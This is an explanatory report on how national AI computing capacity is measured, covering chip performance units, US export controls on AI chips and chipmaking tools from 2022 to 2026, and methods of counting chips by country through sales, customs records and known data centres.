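# National compute for training large AI models, and how export controls change it: how to measure and forecast both

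## What AI compute is and what it means for a country to have it

In AI, "compute" means computing capacity, either the chips that carry out a model's arithmetic or the arithmetic itself. Almost all of it comes from AI chips, which perform huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. To train a leading language model, a developer needs tens of thousands of these chips running for weeks or months, and then needs more chips to answer users' requests. Few companies can make such chips, and since October 2022 the United States has used that fact to limit which AI chips and chipmaking machines Chinese companies can buy. A rule of November 2026 extends the limits to computing power they rent.

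To judge what export controls do, an analyst has to estimate how much compute each country has. The estimate depends on the unit, because chips differ so much in speed that a plain count is a poor measure of compute. It also depends on what "has" means, because a chip can be located in one country, belong to a company from a second and be used by a company from a third.

### How an AI chip works

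A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training and running it both consist mostly of multiplying grids of numbers. The basic circuit for this is the multiply-accumulate unit, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, trace how Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, packed more of these units together over time. Nvidia's first "tensor cores", in 2017, each performed 64 multiply-accumulates per tick of the chip's clock, enough to multiply two four-by-four grids.

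These circuits sit on a piece of silicon called the logic die. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside it, in stacks of memory chips that hold the weights and feed them to the logic die. Both rest on an interposer, a base layer with thousands of fine wires that connect them. The largest practical logic die is about 850 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models. Designers who want more speed therefore place several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, combine two large dies and eight stacks of HBM.

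No single chip can train a large model, so compute also depends on the links that let chips exchange results. These are very fast within a group of chips and slower between groups. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 chips into one fast group. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, connects 384 of its Ascend chips across 16 racks, using more chips to partly make up for each one being weaker.

Training and inference (running a finished model to answer requests) place different demands on these parts. In training, thousands of chips each process a share of the data or of the model, and at every step they must combine their corrections to the weights before continuing. This requires fast arithmetic and fast links, because slow links leave processors idle. Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte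 it fetches from memory. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and must read the weights again for each token, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor, usually limits the speed.

Huawei makes two versions of its Ascend 950 to suit the different demands of the two stages. Both have the same logic dies, but the 950PR, for prefill, has cheaper memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT has HBM that delivers 4. To write one token for one user, a chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights must read all 70 gigabytes. That takes the 950DT 17.5 milliseconds, which caps it at about 57 tokens a second, and takes the 950PR 44 milliseconds, or about 23 tokens a second. The arithmetic, roughly two operations per weight, would take either chip about 0.14 milliseconds. Operators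 reduce the arithmetic units' idle time by serving many users together, so that one reading of the weights yields a token for each of them, but memory is still the tighter limit in much of decode. Engineers call this comparison of memory and arithmetic limits a roofline analysis, and Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends it for matching chips to workloads.

### The units

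A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one multiplication or addition. FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its speed. Many writers use "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for both, so readers have to check which they mean.

A speed rating also needs to state the precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number, because the same chip can have a different speed at each precision. As a rough rule, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), halving the bits doubles the speed, and AI developers have moved from 32 bits down to 8 or even 4.

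US export rules handle this with total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by bit length. The formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, and the 2 follows the industry's habit of counting each one as two operations. In the rule's own example a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16. Where different precisions give different results, the highest one counts. The rule also tells the reader to use the rating for dense matrices. Datasheets often print a second rating for "sparse" ones, in which half the entries are zero, and it can be twice as high.

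Analysts who add up whole fleets of chips prefer to count in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e rating is its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022 and performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) rates Amazon's Trainium2 at about two-thirds of an H100. Nvidia's older A100 rates a little under a third, so Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* counts 147,645 of them as 46,554 H100e. A conversion can include a guess that the resulting figure doesn't show. For example, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* found no published 8-bit rating for Huawei's Ascend 910C, so it doubled the chip's 16-bit rating.

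Some estimates derive H100e from TPP instead, as Epoch AI does when it compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's. The two methods agree for a chip whose speed exactly doubles when the number of bits halves. They differ for a chip designed to favour 4-bit arithmetic, because TPP is calculated at whichever precision gives the highest value, while the 8-bit count always uses 8-bit speed. It is therefore worth checking which method was used for each H100e total before comparing them.

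### What peak speed misses

All of these ratings describe a chip's arithmetic under ideal conditions. The table sets that beside memory bandwidth for four chips, with rounded figures.

| Chip | TPP | Arithmetic relative to H100 | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Bandwidth relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16,000 | 1 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 | 8 | 2.4 |
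| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The two Ascend chips have the same TPP but differ greatly in decode performance. The B300 has almost seven times the arithmetic performance of the 950DT but only twice the bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes that the B300 costs $40,000 and the 950DT $20,000, though the 950DT price is a guess. At those prices, the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar.

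Software has the opposite effect, because developers have spent many years tuning code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's counterpart, CANN, is much less mature. Epoch AI therefore thinks that Huawei's chips deliver less in practice than their H100e rating implies. Nobody has reliably estimated the shortfall, but an analyst should treat an H100e of Ascends as probably worth less than an H100e of Nvidia chips, at least for training.

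It is harder to say whether H100e totals overstate or understate the growth of inference capacity over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double, which suggests that the totals overstate growth. A newer index that counts memory and links as well as arithmetic suggests the opposite. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. The links may explain much of the difference. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) also found a clear advantage for chips joined by a fast network across a whole rack, using a benchmark that replays the work of coding agents and counts how many a system can serve per megawatt. Inference capacity also depends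 on how the work is arranged. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of an Nvidia design that assigns prefill and decode to separate groups of chips and so gets more out of the hardware with no change in its peak speed.

H100e works well enough as a unit for training compute if the chips are broadly similar, but for inference it can be off by a factor of two or more.

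### From chips to training compute

The compute that goes into one model follows from four numbers:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of each chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (seconds)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100 percent because chips wait for memory, for one another and for repairs.

An H100 training at 16-bit precision has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 of them running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers have disclosed little since early 2025, so other runs may have been larger. Matching Grok 4's total in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100s at the same utilisation.

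The most common mistake with this formula is mixing precisions. H100e is based on 8-bit speed, so if the developer trained at 16 bits, an analyst who multiplies H100e by the 8-bit peak will get twice the true figure.

### Located, owned or used

Suppose the world has 200,000 H100e, in four data centres. The largest, with 100,000, is in Northland, where a local company owns it and a local developer uses it. Two more are in Midland, which has cheap electricity and no AI developers. A Northland cloud company owns one, with 50,000, and a Southland company owns the other, with 30,000. A Southland developer rents both. The fourth, with 20,000, is in Southland and belongs to a Southland company that uses it itself.

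| Country | Located there | Owned by its companies | Used by its companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 100,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Midland | 80,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Southland | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

Southland has 10, 25 or 50 percent of the world's compute, and each figure is correct under a different definition of "has". A customs officer who wants to know what has crossed Southland's border needs the 10 percent figure. Someone forecasting which models its developers can train needs the 50 percent figure, reduced to account for the risk that a foreign government or landlord could cut off access to the 80,000 H100e outside Southland's jurisdiction.

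AI developers often use compute they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, rent nearly all their compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e, from its competitor xAI. Because both companies are American, the deal didn't change any country's total. If the tenant had been Chinese, the deal would have changed national totals based on who uses the compute, but not the other national totals.

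Published estimates differ in which of these they count. Epoch AI's import count uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips ended up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns chips to the companies that bought them, and its total for China excludes both smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate includes only hardware that physically entered China. Its count by use covers five American developers, so it gives no total for China. These differences partly explain why China's share is about 10 percent in the import count and just over 5 percent in the ownership count, though the two also cover different periods.

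### Why governments control chips

Developers have found that larger training runs produce better models, so predictably that they commit billions of dollars to a run before they know the result. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calls the scaling of compute the key physical trend behind progress at the frontier. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI can restrict chips more effectively than ideas, data or people, which cross borders easily. Chips are physical goods, and a leading developer needs so many that they are hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts xAI's Colossus, the most powerful cluster in March 2025, at about $7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts of power. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules, targeted such "large clusters" on national security grounds in its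 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, but it never enforced the rule.

AI chips also depend on very few companies. Nvidia designs the chips that provide about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the HBM, which TSMC joins to the logic dies. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds them. The US government can restrict the supply of chips to a whole country if it can persuade or compel these few companies and their governments to cooperate.

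The argument has three weaknesses. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, buyers can smuggle or rent chips they may not import, and a restricted country has a strong reason to build its own supply chain. China is building one, and its position shows both the force and the limits of the controls. SMIC, its leading chipmaker, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines and fits only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does. Yet Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, partly from foreign components that it stockpiled or smuggled.

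## What the chip controls forbid and how to test a chip against them

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes technical thresholds for AI chips, and a company needs a licence to send China a chip above them. For most of the period since 2022, BIS has reviewed these licence applications under a "presumption of denial", which in practice is close to a ban. A chip below every threshold normally needs no licence and can be sold in any quantity. Nvidia has designed three data-centre chips, the A800, the H800 and the H20, to sit just below the thresholds then in force, and each time the government responded by changing the rules.

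Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a rule covering only exports from the United States would not apply to them. BIS therefore uses "foreign direct product" rules, which extend the licence requirement to items that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created two of these rules, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers, and set the first chip thresholds.

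### October 2022: arithmetic and links

BIS announced the thresholds on 7 October 2022, and those for chips took effect two weeks later. They form entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of controlled goods. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- its speed times bit length, the measure that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), came to 4,800 or more
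- it could exchange 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more with other chips, counting both directions and all connections except those to volatile memory such as HBM.

Nvidia's A100, then the standard training chip, scores 4,992 and has 600 GB/s of link bandwidth, so it narrowly met the thresholds for control. BIS gave military reasons for the controls: weapons design (including nuclear and hypersonic weapons), faster battlefield decisions, and surveillance.

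Because a chip had to meet both conditions to be controlled, Nvidia could avoid the rule by slowing only the links. The A800 matched the A100's arithmetic speed, but its links ran at 400 GB/s. In 2023, the H800 matched the arithmetic speed of the much faster H100 but cut the link speed from 900 GB/s to 400. The connection to the host computer also counts, but it adds only 64 GB/s to the A800 and 128 GB/s to the H800, so both stay below 600 GB/s.

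The lost bandwidth slows training, but how much depends on the software. Suppose a training step on H100s takes 70 milliseconds of arithmetic and 20 of communication. At 400 GB/s the communication takes 45 milliseconds, so the step lengthens from 90 to 115 and the cluster does 22 percent less work per hour. Engineers can avoid most of that loss if they can run the communication during the arithmetic. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, designed its training code for the slower links and trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

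The rule limited inference even less. A model that fits on one chip doesn't use the links between chips, and the H800 had the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as the H100.

### October 2023: arithmetic and density

A year later, BIS had concluded that chips below its thresholds could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) revised the test with effect from 17 November 2023. The revision removed the condition on link speed (BIS press release, 2023), so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, however slow its links.

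That alone would have invited another workaround. A designer could cut a fast chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and a buyer could wire them together again. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A quarter of an H100, for example, would have a TPP of about 3,960, well under 4,800. But it would also have a quarter of the silicon, so its density would still be about 19, the same as the full chip's, and the new rule would cover it.

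The applicable area covers every logic die with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that chipmakers use at about 16 nanometres and below. A designer therefore can't lower the chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon from an older process. Adding silicon with non-planar transistors lowers it, but costs money and takes up factory capacity.

The two measures together sort data-centre chips into three groups:

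| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Free | Free | Notify | Licence |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Free | Notify | Notify | Licence |
| 4,800 or more | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |

"Licence" marks the chips in paragraph 3A090.a, which Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes as the most powerful data-centre chips. "Notify" marks the chips in paragraph 3A090.b, which an exporter can send to China under the Notified Advanced Computing exception if it tells BIS first and BIS raises no objection within 25 days. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are unrestricted below 4,800 and fall under the notification procedure above it. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card exceeded that limit,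 so the company made a slower version for China, the 4090D.

The 2023 rule also covered more buyers. BIS had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, so it extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, wherever they operate. It also required licences for exports to several dozen countries where it feared diversion, but presumed approval there for buyers without a Chinese headquarters or parent. The requirement for Chinese companies abroad is still in force. BIS confirmed it in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). "D:5" is the group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

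### Running the test

You can classify a chip by calculating its TPP from the dense ratings, dividing that by the area of its advanced logic dies, and looking up both results in the grid. The inputs below come from Nvidia's published specifications, except for the H20's ratings, which come from trade press reports.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Logic die (mm²) | Density | Links (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
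|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence | Licence |

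The H800 passed the 2022 test only because its links were slow enough, since its TPP was more than three times the threshold. The chip failed once BIS dropped the condition on links.

The H20 passes because it falls just short of both notification bands. Its TPP of 2,368 is below the 2,400 at which the first band begins. The second band begins at a TPP of 1,600 but only covers chips with a density of 3.2 or more, and the H20's density is 2.9. Its density is low because it uses the same large die as the H100 with much of the arithmetic switched off, and the idle silicon still counts as area. With the same performance on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the chip would have had a density above 3.2 and needed a notification.

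A designer who wanted more speed without a notification would have had to keep the chip's performance density below 1.6. At a TPP of 4,799, that takes about 3,000 square millimetres of advanced silicon, more than three dies of the largest practical size. The rule doesn't forbid such a chip, but it would be very expensive and have less than a third of an H100's TPP.

The easiest mistake in the calculation is to use the sparse rating, which would give the H200 a TPP of 31,664. This error doesn't change the H200's status under the 2023 rule, but it would wrongly put the chip above the 21,000 limit that BIS introduced in 2026.

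### What the H20 kept

The 2023 test does not limit memory bandwidth, and the H20 has about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100. BIS had also dropped its condition on links between chips, so Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 GB/s. The H20 is therefore good for part of inference, though it is poor for training.

In training, a developer needs 6.7 H20s to match the peak arithmetic of one H100. The H20 has a similar disadvantage in prefill. But in decode, which is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the H20 can serve a single user about 20 percent faster than the H100.

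The advantage shrinks as the operator serves more users at once, because each user adds about two operations per weight while all of them share one reading of the weights. With one-byte weights, the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck when

number of users = peak speed ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth in bytes per second)

This comes to 37 users for the H20 and 295 for the H100. The H20's output stops rising beyond 37 users, while the H100's can reach almost seven times that level if its memory can hold 295 conversations. Long conversations help the H20, because the chip must also read each user's stored context, which uses a lot of bandwidth and relatively little arithmetic.

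Valuing an H20 at 0.15 H100-equivalents is therefore about right for ordinary training but far too low for decoding long answers. The right value for reinforcement learning falls in between, because much of that training consists of generating trial answers, which is decoding work.

### Memory and chipmaking tools

BIS controlled memory in December 2024, but only as a component. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* quotes the new paragraph, 3A090.c, which covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack delivers about 820 GB/s from roughly 120 square millimetres, a density of nearly 7, which is well above the limit. The older HBM2 is above it too. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes an exception for HBM with a density below 3.3 when a company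 from the United States or a close partner ships it directly to a packaging site under certain conditions.

The HBM rule doesn't apply to memory inside a finished chip whose main function is processing. Huawei could no longer legally buy the HBM stacks its Ascend chips needed, but Chinese cloud companies could still buy H20s containing the same kind of memory. The rule slowed China's own chip production without restricting the memory bandwidth it imported in finished chips.

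Controls on chipmaking tools began in October 2022. They restrict the equipment itself and the supply of less advanced items to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. A logic chip counts as advanced if it uses non-planar transistors or a process of 16/14 nanometres or below. The 2022 rule also requires "US persons", including American engineers working abroad, to get a licence before they support these factories.

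A companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the equipment list a year later. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), the December 2024 package then added controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software tool. It also put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, whose members need a licence even for many ordinary goods.

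The United States needed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment too, because ASML and Tokyo Electron could otherwise have replaced American suppliers. The Dutch government had withheld permission to export extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. In September 2023 it began to require licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines as well. These use the previous generation of lithography but can still print fine circuits if the factory exposes each layer several times. A year later it added two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, which the United States had already restricted. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, including equipment for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. Its list doesn't name China, but exports to China need individual licences, while exports to 42 friendly destinations go through a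 simpler licensing process.

These controls act slowly because Chinese factories keep the machines they bought before each rule, and they had time to order more between the American, Dutch and Japanese dates. BIS defended the immediate start of the 2022 rule by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key tools and stockpile parts.

A further due-diligence rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), of 16 January 2025, deals with customers who misdescribe their chips. A contract factory such as TSMC sees the design but has to take the customer's word for much of what the finished chip will do, so the rule requires factories to presume that a logic chip at 16/14 nanometres or below belongs in 3A090.a. A factory can set the presumption aside if, for example, BIS has approved the designer, or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has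 fewer than 30 billion transistors (the A100 has 54 billion).

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the same week the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere and sorted countries into three tiers:

- **The first tier**, the United States and 18 close partners such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could go on buying almost freely, though with certification for some transactions.
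- **The second tier**, most of the world, would have had a ceiling for each country of 790 million TPP through 2027, about 50,000 H100s, with extra room for approved data-centre operators and for small orders.
- **The third tier**, the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, stayed under the presumption of denial.

The rule measured chip quantities by total TPP, so a buyer could not get around a ceiling by choosing slower chips. A first-tier shipment above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, needed a certificate filed with BIS in advance, according to a summary on JD Supra. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

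Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). Earlier that month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It remained in the regulations until the November 2026 rule on rented computing power formally rescinded it, including its tiers, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

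A forecast from early 2025 that applies the second-tier ceilings to Malaysia or the Gulf states therefore models a limit that never applied. It is equally easy to make the opposite error and assume that the May 2025 announcement lifted all the controls. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) points out that the announcement suspended only the requirements that the Diffusion Rule had added. The licence requirements of 2023 continued to apply.

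### From the H20 letter to licences for the H200

The US government restricted sales of the H20 to China without changing the published thresholds. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 test had left out both kinds of bandwidth. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a use that BIS had restricted since 2022.

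Such letters are hard for an analyst to track because they go to individual companies, and the public learns of them only if the company discloses them. In the spring of 2025, anyone who tested the H20 only against 3A090 would have wrongly concluded that it could be exported without a licence.

In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. The change in how the government answered applications reversed the effect of the licence requirement, but exporters still had to apply. In August President Trump said the government would take 15 percent of the revenue.

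President Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee (JD Supra, 2026). The H200 performs arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has 4,800 GB/s of memory bandwidth, so the decision opened the way for China to buy full-strength training chips one generation behind Nvidia's best.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

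| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review of exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X falls within the first limit by less than half a percent, so BIS presumably chose the limit to fit that chip. This was the first published threshold for finished AI chips to include memory bandwidth.

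The 2022 and 2023 limits determined when exporters needed a licence, while the 2026 limits determine only how BIS reviews the application. The applicant must also meet many conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips in every shipment. The exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. It must also describe the buyer's security and name any remote users from China and seven other countries.

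The most important condition for a national estimate is a ceiling on volume. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of that product that American customers have received since its launch. If they have received a million H200s, up to 500,000 can go to China and Macau. The ceiling rises only while Americans keep buying the chip, and they may buy few H200s once newer chips are plentiful. A chip that Nvidia made only for China would have a ceiling of zero. BIS's summary also limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so a new chip designed to fit the threshold would not qualify.

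The government seems to collect its fee through the laboratory requirement. Chips from Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, where they would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Shipments to China from countries other than the United States and sales to Chinese companies abroad remain under the presumption of denial. A Chinese company can therefore seek case-by-case review for a data centre in Shanghai but not for one in Singapore.

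Congress has played a small part in the chip controls. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over rented computing power, was still a proposal when BIS restricted remote access without it in November 2026 (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. BIS can change its thresholds without advance notice or public comment, as it did in January 2026, so a multi-year forecast should allow for both tighter and looser limits than today's.

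## Counting the world's AI chips by country

The controls restrict where chips can go, so judging them requires knowing where the chips are. No official body counts them worldwide. Researchers estimate the totals from chipmakers' sales and their customers, from customs records, or from the data centres they can find. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the most recent estimate, uses customs records and reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. All three methods put the United States far ahead, but estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 percent, mostly because the methods count different things.

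### Sales and customers

The sales method starts from chipmakers' accounts. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter but seldom says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales figures takes the revenue from computing products, removes the 1 to 5 percent that it attributes to software and cloud services, and converts the rest into chips:

chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ its average price

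Suppose a company earns $20 billion from a $40,000 chip rated at 2.5 H100e and $10 billion from a $25,000 chip rated at 1 H100e. It has sold 500,000 of the first and 400,000 of the second, or 1.65 million H100e in all. An analyst who estimates both prices 10 percent too low will get a total 11 percent too high.

Nvidia has occasionally disclosed its total shipments of Hopper and Blackwell chips, its two main generations since 2022, so researchers can check their estimates against those totals. Epoch AI thinks most of its sales estimates are accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. It is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon, whose chip volumes it has to infer from indirect evidence. Its count covers only chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so it leaves out smaller Chinese designers. The count includes chips that have since worn out and delivered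 chips that may not start running for weeks or months.

This method put the world's stock above 15 million H100e in data published in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Three months later, Epoch AI estimated that Google owned around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million at the end of 2025.

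The second step is to assign the chips to owners. Nvidia says its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts estimate each customer's share. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership figures attributes 21 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue through 2024 to Microsoft, 11 percent to Meta, and 8 percent each to Amazon and Google. Researchers then compare these shares with what each company spends on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment while Meta was expanding its AI data centres. Epoch AI thought this unlikely, so it raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13 percent.

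Large customers also get more chips for their money. If they make up a share *h* of the market and pay a discount *d*, then compared with a buyer at the average price they get

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

times as many chips per dollar. With half the market and a 10 percent discount, that is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 6 percent more.

According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These "hyperscalers", which run the largest fleets of data centres, are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Google owns the most because of its TPUs, AI chips it designs for itself, which make up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100e. Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, about a fifth of Google's share.

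Sales figures don't show where an owner puts its chips. American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, and Epoch AI doesn't break down their chips by country. About a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to customers that aren't listed separately in the ownership data. Many of these customers are smaller cloud companies, including some that build government-backed projects in countries such as France and Canada.

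Smuggling also distorts the shares. When a server assembler in Southeast Asia diverts Nvidia chips to China, Nvidia has still recorded the sale, so the chips count toward the world total but under the wrong owner. The 5 percent share for Chinese companies excludes them.

### Customs records

Customs officers record what crosses a border, its value and the country it came from. An analyst can use those records to estimate how much compute a country gains in a year:

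compute added = imports + domestic production − exports

Counting chips by country measures where they are, whoever owns them, so it is the natural method for judging a rule about exports. But AI chips are hard to find in trade records, and the figures for semiconductors are a poor guide. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) notes that the United States exports more chips to South Korea than it imports from there, and that its chip trade with Taiwan is roughly balanced, although Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips that American companies buy. This is partly because most AI chips travel inside servers or mounted on circuit boards, which customs officers record as computer equipment. Analysts therefore have to search the computer equipment records and separate AI servers from ordinary ones, usually by their price or route.

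Many of these servers also pass through a third country before reaching the buyer. Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose by 146 percent in the year to June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Computer servers led the increase, with imports worth $28.4 billion, while Mexico's server exports also grew rapidly. An analyst who counted only imports would wrongly conclude that Mexico had become one of the world's largest users of AI compute.

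Subtracting exports corrects import figures for re-exported chips only if the analyst counts chips rather than dollars. Suppose a country imports $28 billion of boards and unfinished servers, adds cabinets and cooling, and exports finished machines worth $33 billion. Subtracting the dollar values implies that its compute shrank by $5 billion, which is impossible if it started with none. If the imports contained 700,000 chips and the exports 690,000, 10,000 chips stayed in the country.

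Two trading partners' records can also disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. An estimate based on Chinese import records can therefore include some smuggled hardware that was declared on arrival, which the exporters' records would miss. Neither set of records includes chips that nobody declared.

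### Known sites

The third method is to list data centres one by one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists about 500 systems that had started up since 2019, found by searching company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and records of AI models. To be included, a system needed at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest one at the time. When Epoch AI published shares from these data in May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the total and China 15 percent.

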